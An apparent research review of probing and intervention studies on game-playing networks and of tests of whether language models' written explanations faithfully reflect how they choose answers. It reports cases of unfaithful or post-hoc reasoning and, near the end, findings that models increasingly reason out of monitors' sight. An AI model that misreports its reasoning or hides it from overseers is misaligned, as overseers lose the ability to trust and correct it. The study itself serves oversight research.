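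Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, given only as lists of squares. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorised games, they trained a second version without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The second version's error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

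Li and colleagues' linear probes were wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% for a random network. Nonlinear probes, which have a small layer of computation of their own, reduced the error to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had read OthelloGPT's board poorly because they were trained to label discs as black or white. OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players, and it encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe trained with these labels read 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for one trained with black and white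 labels on the same network.

A small table shows why the labels matter so much:

| Player to move | Encoded as | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

"Mine" means black in one row and white in another. A linear probe has to give "mine" a fixed weight towards black or towards white, and either choice is wrong half the time. Adding a weight for whose turn it is doesn't help, because the turn alone doesn't indicate the colour. The nonlinear probe can combine "mine" with whose turn it is. Karvonen avoided the problem in chess by training one set of probes for White's turns and another for Black's.

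A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks some fact, because the researchers may have probed for it in the wrong form. The linear encoding also doesn't need a large network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a version with four layers and one attention head gave similar results to the original, which has eight of each.

### Changing the encoded board

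A probe can detect information in a network's activations that the network never uses. To test whether OthelloGPT uses its encoded board, Li and colleagues changed the encoding without changing the list of moves the network was given. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

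Nanda and colleagues did the same by simple addition:

new activations = old activations + α × (direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty")

The direction comes from the linear probe for that square, and α sets the size of the change. The researchers took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted illegal moves among them and legal moves missing from them. These are the average numbers of errors per position:

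| Change to the encoded board | Errors without the change | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable position (Li) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable position (Li) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by addition (Nanda) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by addition (Nanda) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable positions give the most convincing evidence that the encoded board affects the network's predictions. No legal game leads to them, so the network can't have seen moves from them in training, yet its predictions match the legal moves on the altered board almost perfectly. Probe accuracy is weaker evidence because it could have been just as high if the encoded board had no effect on the predictions.

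In chess, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the encoded board. This edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92%. The illegal moves made without the edit were usually moves of the missing piece. The editing was less precise than in Othello, since deleting one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the encoding.

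A network may not always get its moves from the encoded board, even if editing that board changes its moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer in which all 64 squares were correct with the earliest layer in which the predicted moves were correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board. This became more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Edits to the board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average. The network seems to have a shortcut for easy positions as well as the longer route through the board, so an explanation that describes the longer route could be wrong about a particular move.

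The type of training data matters too. *From States to Dynamics* recounts work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on an OthelloGPT trained on real championship games. That model did not treat the same board as the same state when different openings had led to it. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. Language models learn chess from human games, so they may resemble this model more than the one trained on random play.

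### What 0.745 is worth

Garg, an independent researcher, proposed a way to tell how much a probe score actually shows. In Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, every score is compared with two reference points. The *floor* is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a simple summary of the input, without using the network. The *ceiling* is the best accuracy that the full input allows. The *headroom* is the difference between them, and the useful figure is the share of it that the probe recovers:

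share = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, Garg's strictest summary records which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but it leaves out flips, so it describes the board as if Othello had no captures. A classifier given this summary gets about 80% of squares right. The maximum is exactly 100%, because the moves fully determine the board. Accuracy above the 80% baseline therefore measures only whether the network has kept track of the flips.

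Garg trained new probes on the original OthelloGPT:

| Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.745 | 0.80 | −30% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.892 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 0.986 | 0.81 | 92% |

For the first row, the rounded figures give (0.745 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.055 / 0.20, or about −28%; the published −30% uses unrounded ones. The score of 0.745 is higher than the 0.46 or so from guessing "empty" every time, but lower than someone would get by noting where each player had put discs and ignoring every capture. For the last row, the calculation is (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.176 / 0.19, or roughly 92%. The relative labels make it clear that the network tracks the flips.

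The 45% for the nonlinear probe probably understates what the network encodes. Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than Li and colleagues used, and describes the results as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe was right 98.3% of the time, or about 91% of the headroom if the two sets of test positions are comparable.

The share of the headroom that a probe recovers also depends on which summary sets the floor. If the summary includes only the move number and the square's location, the floor drops to 0.62 and the linear black-and-white probe recovers 33% of the headroom. Both figures are correct, but only the earlier, stricter floor isolates the flips.

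For the same reason, some chess probes show less than they seem to. Karvonen's networks had to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, but a chatbot given a FEN has the whole board in its prompt, where a short program could read it without any knowledge of chess. A probe that finds the current position in the chatbot's activations may only be finding a copy of the prompt. A probe has much more room to outperform such a program on the position three moves into the model's own analysis, which the prompt doesn't give.

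Garg's method doesn't test whether a network uses what the probe finds. It helps researchers to decide whether there is anything worth editing.

### Neurons that follow rules

To predict a legal move, the network has to represent the board and apply the rules to it. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual neurons that apply the rules.

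For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict how active it would be. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, here at most four, such as "is this square empty?" and "is the disc next to it the opponent's?" The answers that lead to a high predicted activation can then be written as a rule. For example, a neuron might respond when one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own. This pattern makes the empty square a legal move.

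In layer 5, such decision trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced each of these neurons with its tree, but did far worse when they removed the neurons.

Singh and colleagues then tested whether a neuron's rule described its effect. A move can be legal because of a diagonal in one position and because of a row in another. They switched off the neurons for one pattern and compared the damage in positions with that pattern and positions where only a different pattern made the same move legal:

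| Effect on the legal move | Targeted pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability, all 60 squares | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Falls below 1%, leaving out 12 central squares | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The abstract says the effect is roughly 5 to 10 times stronger for the targeted pattern, but in the detailed results the ratio ranges from about 2 to 10, depending on the measure. The effect is also small in absolute terms. Even in the best case, the move's probability collapsed in only 7.7% of positions, so the network must have other ways of recognising that the move is legal.

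Rules like these are the closest thing to a ground truth for explanations. If a network could write "this square is legal because of the diagonal", researchers could switch off the neurons for that diagonal and see whether the prediction changed. But this would test only explanations of why a move is legal, which are far simpler than explanations of why it is good.

### Signs of an illegal move

*From States to Dynamics* tests whether the activations also reflect a broken rule. The researchers took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one and ran OthelloGPT on both versions. The illegal move either placed a disc on an occupied square, trapped no opposing discs, or was legal only for the opponent.

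A linear probe trained on labelled examples separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen illegal move a higher "illegal" score than a randomly chosen legal one 94% of the time. A probe that also classified the type of violation was right in 78% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

The researchers also tried a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. After each move, it measures how far the activations have shifted:

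step length = distance between the activations after this move and after the previous one

The detector compares each step with the usual length at that stage of a legal game, then looks for a point where the next four steps become shorter than the four before. It reached an AUROC of 0.68, where 0.50 is chance. Applying it to the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into simpler components, raised the figure to about 0.75. The detector was worst at detecting discs placed on occupied squares (0.60), although the rule against this is the easiest to state.

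The researchers introduced all of these violations. When OthelloGPT generated 1,000 games itself, 115 contained an illegal move. Those moves may be harder to detect, because a network that encoded "this move is illegal" clearly enough might not have chosen it. The researchers also did not edit the activations to test whether the signal affects play.

A similar signal in a chess model that explains its moves would help identify the causes of the illegal moves that Pleiss and colleagues collected. If the activations marked a rook move as illegal while the model justified it in writing, a misread board would be a less likely cause.

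### Hex and Go: readable concepts

Explanations usually mention concepts, such as a trapped king in chess or sente in Go, as well as where the pieces are. Researchers can use probes to look for these concepts too, but it is much harder to show that a concept guides play.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an agent that plays Hex, in which two players fill cells on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The agent combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, as AlphaZero does. The researchers trained probes on the network for nine concepts. For each concept, they built positions that the agent could win only by using it. One of the concepts is the *bridge*, a pair of stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of those cells, the player can connect the stones by taking the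 other.

By the end of training, probes could read the bridge and similar concepts, and the agent used them to win. But in 25% of the tests, the agent still played in a *dead cell*, which wastes a turn because the cell can't affect the result whoever fills it. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent may be indifferent to wasted moves when the outcome is already settled.

The network seems to encode the concept of a dead cell without acting on it, but the evidence is ambiguous. The probes detected dead cells less reliably than the other concepts, so the agent may have failed to recognise some of them. The researchers did not check whether the agent wasted moves on the boards where the probe had found the dead cell, and they acknowledge that they ran no causal test.

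They also found the opposite order during training. The agent began to pass the tests before the probes improved, because the search found useful moves before the network learned them. Probing the network alone would have missed a concept that was already affecting play.

In Go, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, connected activations directly to human explanations. They collected about 10,000 games with comments by volunteer reviewers and fed the positions to two Go networks. Linear probes then had to predict which words the reviewer had used. Scores are again AUROCs, for a network trained on human games and one trained by self-play:

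| Word in the comment | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone near the corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Opponents" | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Go terms were easier to predict from the activations than ordinary words overall, so the activations do contain information related to the concepts people use. But "opponents", one of the ordinary words included for comparison, scored higher than atari, so a high score doesn't show that a network uses the concept to choose moves. The word "opponents" probably tends to appear in comments on certain kinds of position, and the probe detects those positions.

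The same could be true of some Go terms. Atari's low score is also partly due to the labels, since reviewers often don't mention an atari that both players can see. Tomlin and colleagues don't say whether the networks use any of these concepts, and their results would look the same if the networks didn't.

### Moves that Leela has not played yet

The evidence is stronger for Leela Chess Zero, the engine whose network supplies QUEEN with its activations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off Leela's search and tested whether the network still looked ahead to future moves. Leela receives the board directly, so its network doesn't have to reconstruct the position. It also keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so researchers can intervene on one square at a time.

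The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead to the checkmate, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of first move, even though no piece moves to h4 until the third move.

To test this, the researchers altered the puzzle slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the solution no longer worked. They copied the activations for a single square from the altered position into Leela's processing of the original puzzle, and measured how much this lowered the odds of the correct first move. Copying the activations for the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered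 square, the most influential other square reduced them by only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

A probe also predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The network contains about 1.5 million numbers that each pass information from one square to another. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting only the number that links the third move's square to the first move's to zero cut the log odds by over 1.5.

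Unlike the Go probes, these experiments connect the encoded information to the move Leela chooses. They cover only hard puzzles that Leela solves, many involving sacrifices, so they don't show that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and along several lines of play, but the look-ahead varied greatly between positions.

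### Solutions that Leela drops

Leela is also a much clearer example than Hex of a network that encodes the right idea but plays something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final move-choosing stage to the activations of each earlier layer to see which move the network would have played if its processing had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, this produced the winning move at a middle layer, but the network's final output was a different move.

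One of the 15 layers might produce the solution by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The future moves of the winning line were still readable, and interfering with them still made the winning move less likely. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the winning move stayed ahead until the network's last block of computation. In 97% of cases, Leela's estimated chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

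Sacrifices featured in 87% of the dropped solutions, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela's later layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they shifted the activations away from safe play, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles whose solutions it had dropped.

Suppose a network like this could explain its moves, and after playing a quiet rook move it wrote, "I saw that the knight sacrifice leads to mate." A chess engine would confirm the claim, and a probe would confirm that the network had encoded the line, but the statement would not explain why it played the rook move. "The sacrifice looked too risky" would be a poor judgment of the position but much closer to the actual cause of the move.

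QUEEN reads activations from every stage of a Leela network, so it may receive solutions that Leela later drops. Running QUEEN on the forgotten puzzles would show whether it recommends those solutions, and whether its text mentions a sacrifice that it doesn't play.

### The actual, encoded and stated board

For a model that does explain its moves, a probe adds a third board to the comparison. There is the actual board, the board encoded in the activations, and the board implied by the text. In the back-rank position, White's rook stands on d1. The possible combinations are:

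| Actual rook | Encoded rook | Stated rook | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | d1 | d1 | The model read the board correctly and described it correctly. Its reason for the move is still open. |
| d1 | e1 | e1 | The model misread the board. The text is false, but it may faithfully explain a move based on the misreading. |
| d1 | d1 | e1 | The error arose in the writing. The text misreports a board that the model had right. |
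| d1 | e1 | d1 | The text is true, but it hides a misreading that may have affected the move. |
| d1 | e1 | f1 | The model misread the board, and the text doesn't report the misreading either. |

If the text were checked against the board, the first and fourth rows would pass and the others would fail. Even so, the second row is more faithful than the fourth. Claude Sonnet 4.5's report of white kings on d1 and e1 could belong in either the second or the third row. Researchers could tell which only from the model's activations, which aren't available outside the company. Chen and colleagues trained their Go model themselves, so they could look for the misjudged liberties behind its false atari labels.

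A single mismatch is not enough, because probes make mistakes too. Karvonen's probes were wrong on 0.4% of squares. If the errors were independent, about 23% of boards (1 − 0.996^64) would contain at least one misread square. A probe error becomes much less likely if the model's move fits the reading, as when the probe puts the rook on e1 and the model tries to move a rook from e1.

A model computes new activations for every piece of text it writes, so the board it encodes while explaining a move may differ from the one it encoded when choosing it. Okcu and colleagues found that, in their grid world, a probe located the agent far less often after the model had reasoned than before. To check a post-hoc explanation, researchers would need to probe the model both when it chooses the move and when it explains it.

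The first row does not show whether the rook affected the move. Li and colleagues test for this kind of effect with a latent saliency map. They change the encoded state of each square in turn and record how much the probability of the predicted move drops. For the OthelloGPT trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost exactly those that made the move legal, while for the version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too.

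In the back-rank position, the explanation "the king is trapped behind its own pawns" refers to the pawns on f7, g7 and h7. If erasing the encoded pawn on h7 makes Rd8 much less likely, that pawn contributed to the choice. If erasing any of the three pawns changes nothing, but erasing the king does, the model may have chosen Rd8 only because it gives check.

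## Which game results hold in open-ended tasks

Researchers can erase a pawn from a model's internal representation of the board and predict the effect, because the rules of chess fix what that pawn does. No such rules exist for comparing job applicants or summarising a contract. Even so, there is good evidence that the same tests work on these open-ended tasks and fairly good evidence that the same kinds of failure occur, but almost none that the failures are about as common as in games.

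### One method in Go, proofs, code and fact-checking

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the tests. It applies one method to Go commentary, mathematical proofs, code and factual claims. In each field, a program or a labelled dataset supplies a fact to check against, such as KataGo's win rate for a Go position. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained small language models so that this fact could be read from their activations for an explanation. In the code experiment, they also checked whether the written explanations were right.

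Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. Theirs has three parts:

total loss = L_text + λ_claim × L_claim + λ_cons × L_cons

L_text is the usual penalty for predicting the next piece of text badly. L_claim penalises a wrong label after the explanation, such as the wrong win rate. L_cons, the *consistency loss*, is the new part, and the two λ values set how much the added parts count. In Go, the consistency loss works like this:

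1. The model processes a position and then a commentary on it.
2. Software averages the model's activations over the words of the commentary.
3. A linear classifier uses this average to predict which of ten win-rate bands KataGo gave the position (0–10%, 10–20% and so on).
4. When the prediction is poor, training changes both the classifier and the model.

A high score here mainly shows that the training worked, because the training changes the network to make the fact readable. An ordinary linear probe doesn't change the network, so its score reflects what the network had already learned.

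In Go, the classifier found the right band in 81.1% of cases with the consistency loss and 25.1% without it. This comparison is less impressive than it looks because the classifier apparently received no training in the run without the loss. The two outermost bands contain about 56% of the positions, so always guessing the more common of the two would be right at least 28% of the time.

A bigger problem is that the classifier may have recovered an answer already in the commentary, much as a decoder can copy a move from an unmasked chess explanation. The paper's main example is a human reviewer's comment, but according to an appendix, the commentary in this experiment came from templates that drew partly on KataGo's win probability. When Ananthula and Kumarappan swapped in commentary from another position, the classifier chose the band matching the commentary up to 55% of the time and the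 one matching the board about 14% of the time.

The proof experiment separates text from fact more cleanly. It uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Ananthula and Kumarappan paired valid proofs with text describing a flaw, and invalid proofs with text approving them. A classifier trained on the model's activations for the text matched the text in all 200 cases and agreed with Lean's verdict only 1% of the time. A classifier trained on the activations for the proof did the reverse. Either classifier would look perfect in a test where the text and the proof agreed.

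For factual claims, the model had to decide whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. In the version that started from an existing language model, the classifier was right about 84% of the time when it could use the claim's activations and 44% when it could use only the evidence's. But when the researchers changed the evidence and kept the claim, the less accurate classifier followed the new evidence more often (46% compared with 34%). The more accurate one may have relied on whether the claim sounded true or false by itself. The same problem occurs in chess when a decoder finds the move from the board alone.

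The method works wherever correct labels are available, but its score may reflect the board, the proof, the wording of a claim or an answer that leaked into the commentary. Only a control, such as swapping the text, can distinguish between these explanations.

### Correct labels and the wrong explanation

In the code experiment, the models had to explain short programs and label each one with 12 facts, including its running time, its memory use and whether it changes its input. The classifier predicted these facts correctly from the explanation's activations 98.6% of the time with the consistency loss and 28.6% without it.

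The explanations were still wrong. For a selection sort, which orders a list by repeatedly finding the smallest remaining item, the model correctly labelled the running time as growing with the square of the list's length. But it described the program as one that "computes the sum of a list with a single pass", which would take time proportional to the length. The explanations gave the right running time in about 18% of the examples that Ananthula and Kumarappan reviewed, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. None of the 20 explanations reviewed manually described what the program did.

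The researchers had trained the model on examples that paired each program with an explanation of a different one, so a model that learned them well would describe the wrong algorithm. The experiment therefore can't show how often a normally trained model would do so.

A narrower result still holds in open-ended tasks: neither a probe nor a correct label can guarantee that a model's explanation is accurate. This model's activations contained the right facts and the labels were right, but the prose described something else. A developer who checked only the activations and the labels would have passed the model.

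Ananthula and Kumarappan also claim that no weight on the consistency loss could have fixed the explanations. Raising λ_cons from 1 to 10,000 did not improve them. The classifier was already perfect after one pass through the training data, so the consistency loss had almost nothing left to correct. But L_text trained the model to produce mismatched explanations throughout, so the result shows only that the consistency loss didn't overcome that training. It might still help if the same model were trained on matched explanations, which would be easy to test.

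They also use "unfaithful" only to mean that the prose and labels refer to different algorithms. They did not test whether the prose influenced the labels.

### Predicting the next answer

The best evidence for models' explanations comes from a test that needs no engine. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues assume that if an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answer to a similar question.

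Suppose a model reads a patient's details, answers that the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer. It then sees another patient who differs in at most two details, such as age and type of chest pain, and predicts what the first model will answer. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

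gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the predictor.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets covering medical diagnosis, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in plain accuracy.

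An explanation could help simply because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
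| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better than those written by other models, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that other models lack. But the other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the gain evidently comes from knowledge of the task that another capable model also has, and only the remainder is evidence of self-knowledge.

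Depending on the model, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading them. A very small model had the highest rate, and most leading models were at 6% to 9%. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

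This measure avoids a weakness of move recoverability, where any leftover mention of the move can reveal it. Here the predictor already knows the answer, and a leak doesn't help because the next case may have a different answer. The score also subtracts what the predictor could guess anyway. That subtraction was impossible for GPT-4.1-mini's guesses about its own chess moves.

The test would be easy to apply to chess. An observer would learn that a model played Rd8 in the back-rank position, read its reason, and then predict its move in the same position with Black's pawn on h6. If the reason was "The king is trapped behind its own pawns", the observer should expect a different move, because the king can now escape. If it was "I give check whenever I can", the observer should expect Rd8 again. The second explanation would score well if it was accurate, even though giving check whenever possible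 is a poor way to choose moves.

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers and still misdescribe how the model reached them. For example, a model might weigh blood pressure and cholesterol through learned associations, then describe a simple rule that usually gives the same answers. An explanation can also persuade people without helping them predict the model. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing they were did not correlate with how well they helped people predict the model.

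### "No" to both of two opposite questions

Hu and colleagues looked for contradictions between a model's evaluations of mirrored chess positions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, did much the same with factual questions, asking a model whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. If the model consistently answers "no" to both, at least one of its arguments is wrong.

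Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. With the places reversed, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and answered no again. It gave that answer in 126 of 200 attempts. Neither response mentioned that the order of the names mattered.

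The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs and counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions of the question. The model also had to lean towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions, and that leaning had to give the wrong answer on the version it got wrong. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

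These questions have known answers, but the model's reasons are harder to check than a chess position. The wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls, so its argument could accurately reflect what it recalled. Typically, the facts were the only inconsistency in about half of the unfaithful pairs, such as two release dates for one film. Different recall can't explain a further median of 18% of pairs, in which the model used the same facts both times but changed its line of argument, as Gemini did with the river.

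A second experiment used problems from the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for university students. The researchers looked for correct answers that depended on an obviously invalid step. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every whole number n for which a certain equation has solutions. It found a solution for n = 1, tried a single example for n = 2 that failed, and, without checking anything else, wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n. When the researchers showed it this step in a separate conversation, it recognised the error.

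This resembles the good Go moves that LoGos explained incorrectly, because a check of the final answer would find no fault.

Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that tests of this kind only compare a model's outputs with one another, so they measure self-consistency, not faithfulness to the model's inner workings. Arcuschin and colleagues largely accept this. They call what they measure behavioural faithfulness, and treat it as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the internal process. The objection applies equally to most of the chess and Go tests. Studies of a model's internals can partly answer it, and they aren't confined to games. *NeuroFaith* identifies the concepts in a written explanation and tests inside the model whether they influence the answer. Researchers could similarly erase a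 model's encoding of the pawns that a chess explanation mentions.

### Driving explanations and sensor data

Driving is closer to a game than most open-ended work because sensors record where other road users are and software can measure a car's planned path. But driving has no complete list of legal moves and no engine that everyone accepts for evaluating decisions.

*Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) tested Alpamayo-R1, an NVIDIA driving model that outputs a planned path and a short explanation. The researchers ran the model three times on each of 100 recorded traffic scenes. They compared its explanations with automatic labels of nearby vehicles and people, and its stated actions with its planned paths.

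The explanations scored 42.5% overall for fidelity, the average of 35.3% for objects and 49.6% for actions. The object score falls when an explanation omits an object or invents one. If a car and a pedestrian are nearby and the explanation mentions only the car, it scores one half. In 94 of the 282 runs with usable labels, the explanation left out a pedestrian.

The model may have noticed a person it doesn't mention. The researchers counted anyone within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, which can include people walking on the pavement behind it. A short explanation of why the car is slowing down could reasonably leave them out, just as an explanation of a chess move doesn't have to mention every piece on the board.

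Comparing the explanation with the planned path is more informative. In 37.9% of the cases where the explanation stated that the car would stop, the path did not end in a stop. This mismatch resembles the one in Gemma's bandit game, where the model computed one choice and made another. The figure may be somewhat too high, because a path counted as a mismatch if the car was still braking at the end rather than nearly stationary.

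The paper also reports an average consistency of 48.3% between stated actions and paths. This is hard to reconcile with its figures for the four kinds of action it describes in detail, which all matched the path at least 62% of the time. Staying in lane matched it every time.

Mayumu and colleagues then blurred the front camera's images and covered a tenth of the picture:

| What changed | Share of 265 runs |
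|---|---|
| Path and explanation | 83.4% |
| Path only | 14.3% |
| Explanation only | 1.9% |
| Neither | 0.4% |

They call the first row faithful and the second a silent failure, since someone who read only the explanation would not notice that the path had changed. The second row is a real concern, though a slightly different path may still have the same reason. The first row is weak evidence of faithfulness because many explanations would have changed without any blurring. In 88 of the 100 scenes, the explanation varied between runs even when only the random seed changed. Parfenova's experiment with shifted kings and pawns had no control for this variation.

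These studies make it fairly clear that the failures found in games also occur elsewhere. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) divides unfaithful reasoning in general into two kinds. In *post-hoc reasoning*, the model writes steps to justify an answer it has already chosen. In a *spurious reasoning chain*, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. The reasoning of the chess model that wrote about rooks and then pushed a pawn would fit the second description. It might also fit the first if the model had chosen the pawn move before writing anything.

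### Why the percentages do not carry over

LoGos explained 17% of its good moves incorrectly, but this number can't be used to estimate how often a model would wrongly explain a medical or legal judgement, because rates vary too much even within a single study. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the average gain from explanations ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes, with the same models and measure. In the reversed questions, the highest rate for any model was more than 300 times the lowest.

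Results also depend on how thoroughly ambiguous questions are removed from the test. In earlier versions of their work, Arcuschin and colleagues reported rates from 3.2% to 19.6%. After they removed more ambiguously worded questions, the range fell to 0.04% to 13.5%. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are still ambiguous. That is more than enough to explain the few unfaithful pairs found in the best models, so those models may have had no real failures of this kind.

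A longer explanation can also score higher, because one that lists every detail of a case will include the detail that mattered. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, which covers 75 models from 13 families, analyses this trade-off between conciseness and completeness, and how far such scores can be gamed.

Training can also change the rate of agreement. In chess, two models with the same base and similar strength had very different reasoning scores after one was trained on best moves and the other on best lines. Outside games, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This stage made the reasoning more consistent with the output in every setting tested, including in models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less useful by other training. As with move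 recoverability, reasoning can be informative about an answer without having produced it. Still, the result suggests that a low rate of agreement is not fixed for a given model or task.

Recent changes in the leading models are another reason not to rely on older rates. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that companies increasingly use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

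OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI expects both to make future models harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Most of the game studies tested older or much smaller models, so the rates they report may be too high or too low for current ones. Stronger models read the board better and make fewer false statements about it. But if they also find more moves without writing out a calculation, their explanations could become more accurate about the position and less informative about how the models chose their moves.

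### How open-ended work differs from a game

A chess position has few legal moves, only 20 in the back-rank position, so researchers can compare the probability of every move with and without an explanation. Nobody can list every possible reply to an open-ended question such as "How should I tell my brother that I'm moving abroad?" Mayne and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using only questions with two possible answers. They describe extending their measure to free text as an open problem.

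Games also have an agreed measure of quality, so an engine can refute a model's claim that a bad move wins. In editing, two good editors may disagree, both with sound reasons, about whether a paragraph needs cutting. Arcuschin and colleagues note that unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect in such cases, because a hidden preference can lead to a defensible answer. Models may be no less faithful on these tasks, but researchers will find fewer of their failures.

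Recall is also much harder to rule out in open-ended tasks. Researchers can make a chess position unfamiliar to a model by placing the pieces at random, but a question about divorce law probably resembles thousands of pages in its training data.

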